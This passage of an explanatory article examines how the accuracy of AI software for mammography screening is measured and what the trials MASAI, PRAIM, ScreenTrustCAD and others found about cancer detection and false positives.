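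Kerschke and colleagues checked individual spots because a score for the whole examination can be right by accident. In one woman with an invasive cancer, the software gave the tumour no score, marked harmless calcifications elsewhere, and rated the examination 9 out of 10. A study that looked only at the overall score would have counted this as a success, but at a consensus meeting the lack of a score for the tumour would have been a reason to doubt the correct finding.

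The loss of 17 cancers contrasts with the Aberdeen simulation, which lost none under the "no recall" rule. The Aberdeen simulation used Mia, while the Münster study used an early version of a different product, Transpara, on images up to ten years old. The rules also differed. In Aberdeen, a woman skipped the second reader only if both the software and a human reader had cleared her, whereas in Münster the software would have cancelled a recall that three physicians had already agreed on in a consensus meeting.

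## How accuracy is measured on past screening images

Most accuracy figures for screening AI, including the Münster results and most of the Aberdeen workflows, come from retrospective validation. Researchers run the software on mammograms taken years ago in a screening programme, then compare its output with the original readers' decisions and the diagnoses that followed. The women received their results long ago, so the method puts nobody at risk. It is also cheap enough to use on a million examinations, as in the Norwegian evaluation.

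Measured accuracy depends on which images the researchers choose, who reads them for comparison, and how long a woman must stay free of cancer before the study counts her as healthy. In one British evaluation, the same software had a sensitivity of 54% or 91%, depending on which cancers the researchers counted.

### Stored images and known outcomes

Researchers typically take a sample of examinations from a screening archive and link each woman to a cancer register or hospital records. They label her examination "cancer" if a diagnosis followed within a set period and "healthy" otherwise. This labelling rule is the reference standard. They then run the software, apply a threshold to its scores, and calculate sensitivity and specificity for the software and for the original readers.

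Software and readers seldom flag the same number of women, so researchers often set the software's threshold to match the readers on either sensitivity or specificity, then compare the other measure. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) describes a Swedish study that did this with three commercial systems. With specificity matched to the first reader's 96.6%, one system had a sensitivity of 81.9% and the other two about 67%, compared with 77.4% for the reader.

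Comparing software with human readers on past screening images favours the readers, because they decided who got further tests. When a reader flagged a woman with cancer, a biopsy usually confirmed it soon afterwards. A woman flagged only by the software had no such biopsy, because the readers had cleared her. Her cancer enters the data only if symptoms or a later screen reveal it before the study's follow-up ends. Otherwise, the study counts the software's correct flag as a false positive.

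### Samples, readers and sources that mislead

A random sample of 1,000 screening examinations contains only about eight cancers, so many researchers enrich their samples with extra cancer cases. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the share of women with cancer was around 1% or less in samples taken consecutively or at random, and ranged from 7.4% to 73.8% in enriched samples.

Enrichment makes the PPV meaningless unless researchers correct for it. The readers in the worked example had a PPV of 17%, but the same readers would have a PPV of 96% in a test set where half the women have cancer.

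Sensitivity and specificity can still be measured accurately on an enriched set, which has a higher share of cancers than the screened population, provided that the cancers and the healthy women are each representative samples. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested this with VAI.B, a Swedish collection of screening mammograms for checking AI systems. They compared all the examinations from 2017, 867 with cancer and 40,022 without, with an enriched set that kept every cancer but only 4,334 of the healthy examinations. After they weighted each healthy examination about nine times as heavily, the enriched set produced nearly the same accuracy figures as the full year.

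Weighting cannot correct the bias in a hand-picked sample. Some studies in the Freeman review left out images with obvious signs of cancer, and another chose cases partly by how difficult they seemed. In one study, every cancer was one that radiologists had originally missed, which makes the sample a poor basis for comparing AI with radiologists.

Measured accuracy can also be distorted when the cancers and healthy examinations come from different places or periods. When Schurz and colleagues paired cancers from early years with healthy examinations from later ones, the AUC of all three systems they tested rose, and it fell when they swapped the periods. The clinics had changed their scanners and software between the two periods, so the scores partly reflected the equipment. A study that takes its cancer images from a specialist hospital and its healthy images from a screening van could be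 biased in the same way without anyone noticing.

Some studies measure radiologists' accuracy by having them read a test set, instead of using the decisions made at the original screening. Every radiologist then sees the same images, but people read differently when no patient is waiting for the result, which researchers call the laboratory effect. In five studies of this type in the Freeman review, radiologists working without AI had an average specificity between 67% and 79%, meaning they flagged between a fifth and a third of the healthy women. According to the review, the false-positive rate in actual screening is about 2% in Denmark, 3% in the UK and 11% in the United States.

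This makes large improvements easy to report. In one of the five studies, which used images from 285 women, DeepHealth's software had a specificity 24 percentage points higher than that of five American radiologists at the same sensitivity. No screening programme could lower its false positive rate by 24 points, because none has a rate that high.

Testing a model on images from the clinics that supplied its training data can also overstate its accuracy. Setting aside the test images before training stops the model from memorising the answers, but those images still come from the same scanners and the same kinds of patient, and the model may have learned features peculiar to them. Freeman and colleagues cite deep-learning systems that appeared to recognise covid-19 but relied on incidental features of the images. Testing on later images from the same clinics helps only partly, because many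 of the same women return to the same machines. Their review therefore accepted only external validation at other centres.

Choosing the threshold can also leak information from the test images. If researchers try many thresholds on those images and report the one that worked best, they have fitted the software to the images. Only one of the 12 studies in the review had set its threshold beforehand.

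### How long to wait for a diagnosis

Schurz and colleagues used the VAI.B data to measure how much the reference standard matters. They had mammograms from three Swedish regions and diagnoses from the national breast cancer register, which also covers women who move elsewhere in the country. They kept the radiologists' original decisions and changed only the follow-up period, the time after a mammogram within which a diagnosis had to occur for the examination to count as cancer.

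| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity at 93% specificity | Cancers counted for every 93 the radiologists flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 100 |
| 24 months | 73% | 127 |
| 36 months | 54% | 172 |
| 48 months | 33% | 282 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the radiologists made the same correct recalls in every row. Its figures differ between rows because the number of cancers the radiologists could have missed grew, not because their reading got worse.

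Women in these regions typically attend screening every two years. With 12 months of follow-up, most of the cancers counted are those the radiologists themselves found, so their measured sensitivity is bound to be high. Extending follow-up to 24 months adds more interval cancers, and 36 months adds cancers found in the next screening round. For example, if a woman is cleared in 2015 and diagnosed with cancer at her 2017 screen, her 2015 mammogram counts as healthy under the 12-month rule but as a missed cancer under the 36-month rule.

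If the software flags that 2015 mammogram, the short follow-up rule counts the flag as a false positive instead of a detected cancer, and credits the readers with correctly clearing a healthy woman. Short follow-up also inflates the software's sensitivity, because it leaves out cancers that neither the software nor the readers flagged, but it inflates the readers' sensitivity more.

This effect was large enough to change the outcome of the comparison in the VAI.B study. With 12 or 24 months of follow-up, the radiologists outperformed all three commercial systems, but with 36 months, their result was in line with the software's ROC curves. Schurz and colleagues conclude that at least three years of follow-up are needed to avoid a bias towards the radiologists.

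A tie between readers and software doesn't show that the comparison is fair, since one of them may really be better. Longer follow-up also has a problem, because some tumours diagnosed three years later were too small to see on the original image, or not there at all. Software might still flag a woman with such a tumour because her breast tissue resembles that of women at high risk, which would make it a decent risk model but not a better detector. A follow-up period that includes the next screening round is still better for comparing software with readers, as long as nobody assumes a good reader should have seen every later cancer.

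British data show the same reversal with no change in the length of follow-up. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers 194,145 screening examinations.

| | AI system | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 1,718 screen-detected cancers | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Flagged, of 293 interval cancers | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| Flagged, of all 2,011 cancers | 78.0% | 78.6% |

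The first reader flagged five percentage points more of the screen-detected cancers than the software did, but the software flagged more than four times as many interval cancers as the reader. Neither comparison is fair alone. The first favours the reader, because readers helped to find those cancers. The second favours the software, because interval cancers are by definition ones that the programme cleared, so a first reader could have flagged one only if a colleague or an arbitrator then overruled the recall. The reader and the software were level when both groups of cancers were combined, as calculated from the published counts.

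The reference standard also changes how safe a triage rule looks. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found but 34.5% of the interval cancers, or 9.4% of the two types combined. Radiologists had also cleared the examinations that preceded those interval cancers, so leaving the low-score examinations unread would not have caused those misses. But a low score is much weaker evidence that a woman has no cancer than it appears to be when only screen-detected cancers are counted.

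Published studies use different definitions of cancer when measuring accuracy. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found definitions that ranged from screen-detected cancers alone to all cancers within 12 or 24 months. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a product with a reported sensitivity of 90% is better than one with 70% without checking how each study defined cancer.

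### The 2020 *Nature* study and the review that followed

Retrospective studies brought screening AI to wide public attention in January 2020. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Google system's false positive rate was lower than the original readers' by 5.7 percentage points in an American data set and 1.2 points in a British one. The system also missed fewer cancers, by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively. In a separate experiment, it outperformed all six radiologists who read a test set.

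The American result was more striking, but the American readers in the study had unusually low specificity. After weighting to undo the enrichment, it was 80.8%, so they had flagged about 19% of healthy women, compared with the 11% typical of US screening. Freeman and colleagues could not tell whether the women were unusually difficult cases or the radiologists were less expert than most. When McKinney and colleagues trained the system only on British images and tested it on the American ones, its lead in specificity shrank to 3.5 percentage points. This smaller lead is a better guide to how the system would perform at a clinic it had no data from.

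The UK National Screening Committee commissioned Freeman and colleagues to review studies of AI in breast cancer screening. Their review included 12 studies of 131,822 women, none of which measured accuracy prospectively in a working programme. Three of the studies, with 79,910 women in total, compared AI systems with the original readers' decisions. In these, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. In five small laboratory studies, however, with 1,086 women in total, all five systems were more accurate than the average radiologist.

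Freeman and colleagues trusted the larger studies more and concluded that AI was not specific enough to replace double reading. Their version for the committee, *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022), covers seven accuracy studies. They rated all seven at high risk of bias, and none used a British data set that met their criteria. The committee did not recommend AI for the NHS programme.

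Of the 36 systems behind the well-known figure of 34 out of 36, 31 were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge, which tested them all on images from the same Swedish women. When set to match the first reader's sensitivity, the best entry had a specificity of 88%, compared with the reader's 96.7%. The figure therefore mostly reflects how one set of early prototypes performed on one data set.

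Schurz and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the review's 12-month follow-up, which they say favoured the radiologists. This probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The Swedish comparison of three commercial systems also used a 12-month follow-up, on a population that overlapped with the competition's, and one product still beat the first reader, so the quality of the software mattered too.

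Later studies have addressed several of the review's criticisms. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, tested a product on a representative British data set. In Australia, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, avoided enrichment and counted both interval cancers and cancers found in the next screening round two years later. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a later review of articles published between January 2017 and January 2024, included only studies of consecutive women in organised programmes. The British study with 22 readers addressed Freeman and colleagues' objection to simulated arbitration.

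No study of stored images can establish whether the women whom only the software flagged had cancer. Some had a cancer that was found later, some were healthy, and a few may have had a slow-growing tumour that would never have harmed them. The only way to find out is to call such women back for tests, as the Aberdeen and Hungarian services did.

### Google's system on 115,973 NHS examinations

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, is the most thorough answer to the review from stored images. It evaluated a newer version of the *Nature* study's system, using images from 25,000 women at each of five English screening services. Most of the women were screened in 2015 or 2016. British women attend every three years, so the researchers followed them for 39 months to include the next screen. They set the threshold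 for each service on separate, earlier examinations and replaced any woman whose images had been used to train or test the software.

After exclusions, 115,973 women remained, of whom 2,001 had cancer. Of these cancers, 876 were detected at the original screen, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were detected at the next screen. The table compares the software with the first reader, before any arbitration.

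| | Google's system | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Flagged for recall, first screens only | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| With cancer flagged, per 1,000 first screens | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The system flagged about 210 more women with cancer than the first reader did and about 1,000 more women without it, or about five additional false positives for each additional cancer. That ratio is good compared with the trade-offs in the earlier worked example, but false positives still increased, whereas the *Nature* study had reported a decrease. The researchers chose thresholds that favoured sensitivity. In a later analysis, they found that a stricter threshold could reduce false positives to the human level while keeping detection competitive.

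The low sensitivities come from the long follow-up. More than half of the 2,001 cancers were not found by screening at the time, and some may have been invisible. If only screen-detected cancers count, the system's sensitivity is 91.3%, and its specificity is almost the same.

About 800 of the system's correct flags were cancers that the programme found anyway, and about 280 were cancers found later, a quarter of all the interval and next-round cases. Those 280 are the main argument for the software, so it matters whether it had marked the tumour itself. The marks were in the correct breast in 86% to 88% of these cases, far more often than by chance. They were on the exact spot in only 53% to 58% at the two services where the researchers could check. Further tests often cover more of the breast, so a recall for the wrong spot might still have led to the right diagnosis, but not necessarily.

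Readers in ordinary screening do not mark their findings digitally, so the researchers could not determine how often the first reader would have passed the same check. Test sets can provide that comparison. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, compared a commercial algorithm's marks with those of 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 NHS mammograms, though such a test is again subject to the laboratory effect.

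The most favourable result on false positives was among the 16,104 women attending for the first time. The system flagged 39% fewer of them than the first reader did. It also flagged slightly more of those with cancer, although that difference could be due to chance. Comparing the system with the first reader overstates what these women would gain, because arbitration already removes many false alarms. The programme recalled 8.5% of first-time attenders after arbitration, while the software flagged 7.1%, about a sixth fewer.

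Among women who had attended before, the system instead flagged more than the first reader did. The published totals imply rates of about 6.4% for the system and 4.5% for the reader. A likely reason is that readers could check a returning woman's earlier images, while the software, like Mia in Aberdeen, could not. At a first screen, there are no earlier images for either to use. Because six out of seven women in the study were returning, the system flagged more women overall.

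The researchers also simulated a programme in which the software replaces one of the two readers. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitration readings rose by 60%. The cancer detection rate rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the service's arbitration rules. One reader with AI found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. These numbers are optimistic because the simulation counted cancers that reached an arbitrator and could not exclude those the arbitrator would have dismissed.

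The way the sample was selected could have shifted the results. The researchers excluded women with breast implants or non-standard images, which the software cannot process. They replaced most women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, and so may have lost some who struggle to attend. They also added known interval cancers where local records were incomplete. This lowers the readers' measured sensitivity, because readers had cleared those cancers, but the researchers added only enough to match each service's reported rate, so it mostly corrected the records rather than biasing the comparison. A later live test in London showed that thresholds set on the old images flagged too many women on new ones.

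### What a five-point margin allows

The main test in the Google evaluation was whether the software was "noninferior" to the first reader. A new method is noninferior if it is no worse than the old one, or worse by less than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two, and the new method passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

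The margin here was five percentage points of sensitivity or specificity. The system's specificity was 0.9 points lower than the first reader's, so it passed easily. But its false-positive rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.8% for the first reader, which means it flagged almost a fifth more healthy women.

A system with much lower specificity could also have passed the noninferiority test. The first reader's specificity was 95.2%, so the limit was 90.2%. With more than 100,000 healthy women in the study, the confidence interval is only a fraction of a percentage point wide, so a system with a specificity of about 90.4% would have passed. It would have flagged 960 of every 10,000 healthy women, twice the first reader's 480.

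The same five-point margin is stricter for sensitivity. A fall from 43.7% to 38.7% would mean missing about one in nine of the cancers that the reader flagged. An absolute margin is loose when the error it limits is already rare, as false positives are in screening.

The researchers agreed on the margin before the study began and defend it as stringent by the standards of earlier breast screening studies. They also warn that differences can be hard to see in specificity but clear when expressed as false-positive rates. In 2021, Freeman and colleagues had asked for trials with clear stopping rules to prevent AI from lowering a programme's specificity.

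A margin on the ratio of false-positive rates would protect healthy women better. If the software had been allowed to flag at most 10% more healthy women than the first reader, its false-positive rate could not have exceeded 5.3%. At the thresholds used, Google's system would have failed that test overall but passed it comfortably for women at their first screen.

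## What trials and live programmes found in mammography

In the largest studies of AI on current patients, readers with AI found more cancers than readers without it. The change in false positives ranged from a rise of about 8% to a fall of 32%. Researchers used the software and chose the women they compared in different ways across the studies, so these percentages do not all deserve the same weight.

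### MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two methods of reading mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. Because assignment was random, any difference between the groups must be due to the reading method or chance. When MASAI published its final results in January 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

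In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks on any examination that scored 8 or more. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, they were to recall women whose examinations scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

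The table gives the results for all but 19 of the women. The false positives are the recalls minus the cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV | 30% | 26% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
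| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so nearly all the additional recalls were of women who had cancer. The false-positive rate was 14.6 per 1,000 with AI and 14.5 without. With numbers this size, chance could hide a true rise or fall of about 10% in that rate, but not a large change.

The PPV rose from 26% to 30%, entirely because of the additional cancers. No healthy woman was better off.

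The radiologists achieved this with fewer readings. In the trial's interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231.

All these results come from one country and one product, and the researchers collected no data on ethnicity. Swedish radiologists recall only about 2% of women, so they had few false positives to remove. A programme that recalls four times as many could get a different result with the same software.

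### What the interval cancer result means

MASAI's main purpose was to check that cutting the number of readings would not lead to more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

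The researchers had set the noninferiority margin at a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise, so AI narrowly met the margin. MASAI is therefore good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers that surface within two years.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result is not evidence that interval cancers fell. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, though the true figure could lie between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

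The MASAI trial, with about 175 interval cancers, was too small to establish whether AI prevents them. If AI prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need about 1,900 of them, and so more than a million women, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers. In that group, 38 were larger than two centimetres or otherwise more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were not the slow-growing "luminal A" type, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

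The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group.

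Chance may account for part of that gap of 65. The rest are presumably cancers that were detected earlier because of AI. Without AI, some would have been found at the next screen or later, and others never, which would make them overdiagnosed. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity formula. Results from the next screening round would help to separate earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to be found in that round.

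### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use AI

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. That variety makes it a better guide to ordinary practice than MASAI. But it was not randomised, and its result for false positives depends heavily on a statistical correction.

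The software, Vara, tagged the 57% of examinations it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. An alert appeared, with the suspicious area marked, only after a radiologist had judged one of these examinations unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

Each examination had two readers, and each could submit their report in the AI viewer or in the usual viewer without AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one reader used the AI viewer. Radiologists could already see the "normal" tags in the list of waiting examinations, and some read the tagged ones in the AI viewer, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together until an update, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when all the readers had marked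 their findings in the same viewer.

This habit gave the AI group a larger share of easy examinations than the control group. The software had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The researchers had not expected this imbalance and had to change their analysis plan.

The researchers used overlap weighting to compare examinations read with and without AI. They estimated the chance that a reader would use AI for each examination, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then weighted each examination by the chance that it would have ended up in the other group. If one pair of radiologists used AI for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, each of those 900 would have a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.9, so both groups would count as 90 examinations. Examinations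 from a pair who always used AI would have a weight of zero, because that pair would have none without AI for comparison.

The table shows the effect, using figures from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. False positives again equal recalls minus cancers.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, weighted | Without AI, weighted |
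|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False positives | 38.1 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

False positives were 17% higher with AI in the raw data, but 6% lower after weighting. The weighted recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, so the result is consistent with AI making no difference to recalls.

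The correction made AI look better on recalls, which is surprising. The AI group had the easier examinations, and correcting for that alone would have made AI look worse. The improvement must therefore come mostly from correcting for differences between radiologists. Those who used AI most often seem to have been those who recalled more women anyway. Correcting for this is sensible, but it means that the favourable result depends on a model of how individual radiologists behave.

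Adding the women's age, breast density and screening round to that model did not change the detection result. When the researchers adjusted for individual readers instead of pairs, the estimated fall in recalls was 1.5%. They also ran a placebo analysis, which should show no AI effect. The estimate was 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but its confidence interval extended about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a modest bias is possible.

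The weighting may have left one bias uncorrected, because it treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, although they range from slightly unclear images to obvious tumours. If radiologists switched viewers after noticing something suspicious, the most suspicious of these examinations would have been counted in the control group. Employees of Vara's manufacturer also co-wrote the study.

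The evidence that AI increased cancer detection is stronger than the evidence that it reduced false positives. The weighted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the rate was also higher in the raw data. The safety net led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false positives for each cancer. A second reader might have caught some of these cancers without the safety net.

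More than half of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. The minimum follow-up was only 200 days, so the study has no figures for interval cancers yet.

Women in the AI group had slightly more biopsies, 10.4 per 1,000 compared with 9.6, but a larger share of those biopsies found cancer. The rate of biopsies that found no cancer was therefore nearly the same, about 3.7 per 1,000 with AI and 3.9 without.

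### Before and after in Denmark and Spain

The largest reported fall in false positives comes from a study in Denmark, cited by Wang and colleagues, that compared screening before and after AI was introduced. False positives fell from 23.9 to 16.3 per 1,000 women, while cancers detected rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. The positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Reading workload fell by 34%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

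If AI caused all of that, it spared almost a third of the women who would have had a false positive and also found more cancers. An earlier simulation on 114,421 Danish examinations makes the result more plausible. In the simulation, software cleared the examinations with the lowest scores, recalled those with the highest, and left the rest to two radiologists. False positives fell by a quarter (calculated from the counts in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*), and 12 fewer cancers were found out of 791.

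But a before-and-after comparison of a single switch to AI cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. Radiologists may have become stricter about recalls, staff may have left, or more of the women may have had earlier images for comparison.

A study in Córdoba, Spain, had the same design but a different result. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,998 women screened in the first year of using Transpara to the same number screened the year before, matched for age, breast density and type of mammogram. Two radiologists read every examination in both years, and in the Transpara year they saw the AI's marks while they read.

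After AI was introduced, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000, and recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. Elías-Cabot and colleagues take the higher PPV to mean that AI did not increase unnecessary recalls. But subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves about 48 false positives per 1,000 before AI and 52 after, a rise of about 8%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The Córdoba programme had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, so one radiologist wrongly accepting a mark was enough to cause a false positive. The comparison year in Córdoba ran from March 2020 to March 2021, the first year of the covid-19 pandemic. Women who put off screening that year may have had more cancers when they were screened the following year, which would exaggerate the gain in detection.

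### ScreenTrustCAD, with three readers for every woman

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program called Insight MMG each read the same 55,581 examinations, so the study did not have to compare different women. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the radiologists did not see the program's results while they read. If any of the three flagged a woman, her case went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decided whether to recall her. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if only some of the three had taken part.

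| Who could send a woman to the meeting | Cancers found | Recalls | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| Two radiologists and the software | about 269 | about 1,720 | about 1,450 |
| The software alone | about 246 | about 860 | about 615 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the software cut false positives by 6% and increased the number of cancers found by 11. Adding the software as a third reader instead increased detection further, but it also raised false positives by about 5% and sent 38% more cases to the consensus meeting.

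In the last row, the software alone would have led to almost as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists, with fewer than half the false positives. People at the consensus meeting still decided which of the women it flagged to recall. Most of the reduction in false positives came from women whom a radiologist had flagged and the software had not.

This design is stronger than a simulation on stored images because cases that only the software flagged did go to the meeting. As in Aberdeen, though, every radiologist knew that a colleague was also reading, which would not be true in a programme that paired one radiologist with AI. The counts also leave out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and the software and the radiologists may have missed different numbers of them.

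### Thirteen studies combined

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis published in January 2026, pools 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. The recall rate with AI was 1.00 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.15), and the ratio for cancer detection was 1.01.

The ratio for recalls in individual studies ranged from 0.78 to 1.90, and almost none of this variation was due to chance. The 1.90 came from a German simulation that recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the software flagged, with no consensus meeting to remove false positives. No programme in Germany works this way, and the figure is an upper limit on recalls. The simple average of the other 12 studies is about 0.96.

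The effect on recalls also varied with how the software was used. Recalls fell by 11% when it triaged examinations, and the confidence interval did not include zero change. They rose by 12% when it replaced a radiologist, but the interval ran from a 10% fall to a 39% rise.

The triage result, which appears the most favourable on false positives, comes from five studies, four of them simulations. Recalls fell by 8% to 22% in the simulations. In the fifth study, the interim analysis of MASAI and the only one with real patients, recalls rose by 5%. The likely reason is that the simulated programmes automatically cleared women with low scores, whereas in MASAI a radiologist read every examination and could recall anyone.

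MASAI and PRAIM found a gain in detection, but the meta-analysis did not, because nine of its 13 studies were simulations using stored images, which favour the original readers over the software. The other four studies (MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD, Córdoba and a small American study) tested AI in live use, and detection rose in all of them.

That American study covered 12,885 tomosynthesis examinations, each interpreted by one reader, before and after clinics introduced a different product. The recall rate was 11.8% before and 11.7% after. Detection rose from 5.9 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the increase could be chance, so this study, like the one at Johns Hopkins, showed no clear effect.

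The meta-analysis covers articles up to January 2024, so it leaves out PRAIM and the final MASAI results. It is a fair summary of the simulations, but it provides less evidence about AI in live use than its size suggests.

### More cancers or fewer false positives

The live studies differ most on false positives, shown here per 1,000 women and calculated from the published recall and detection figures.

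| Study | How the groups differ | False positives without AI | False positives with AI | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Random assignment | 14.5 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaces a radiologist | Same women | 24.8 | 23.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| PRAIM, weighted | Radiologists' choice | 32.6 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Denmark | Before and after | 23.9 | 16.3 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
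| Córdoba | Before and after | 48 | 52 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

These results may mean that AI mainly helps radiologists find more cancers, while false positives stay about the same. The studies with the best designs support this. MASAI found no change in false positives, and ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM found reductions of about 6%. Only the Danish study reported a large reduction, and its comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

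Programmes found more cancers because they set up the software to do so, and they could have set it up to reduce false positives instead. MASAI's rule for examinations with the top 1% of scores favoured recall, and PRAIM's safety net could only raise suspicion about an examination that a radiologist was about to clear.

PRAIM suggests that false positives could be reduced if radiologists did not read examinations the software tags as normal. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag. Only 20 had cancer, which is about 94 false positives for each cancer. These women accounted for 16% of all recalls in the AI group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, which was screened without AI, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. False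 positives would have fallen to about 26 per 1,000 women, a fifth fewer than in the control group.

The Aberdeen simulation of the "no recall" rule and the software-only result in ScreenTrustCAD also suggest that AI can reduce false positives, but moving the threshold isn't always enough to achieve this. In a Danish simulation with 257,671 examinations, Transpara replaced one of the two readers and did not reduce false positives at either of the two thresholds tested. With the more sensitive threshold, recalls rose from 2.70% to 3.36%. With the stricter one, recalls were almost unchanged at 2.71%, and detection fell from 5.7 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000, though that drop could have been due to chance.

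The evidence that AI finds more cancers without adding many false positives is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces false positives. AI could plausibly reduce them substantially where the software can stop recalls of women with low scores. Stopping these recalls would mean either leaving the women's examinations unread or asking radiologists to overrule their own suspicions, and no randomised trial has yet tested a programme designed to stop them.

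### EDITH in the United Kingdom

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should provide the next large randomised comparison for programmes with double reading. It aims to include about 660,000 women at around 30 centres, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The trial randomises clinic days among three arms, so all the women who attend a centre on the same day have the same type of reading.

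- In the control arm, two readers judge each examination, as now.
- In one AI arm, the software replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed.
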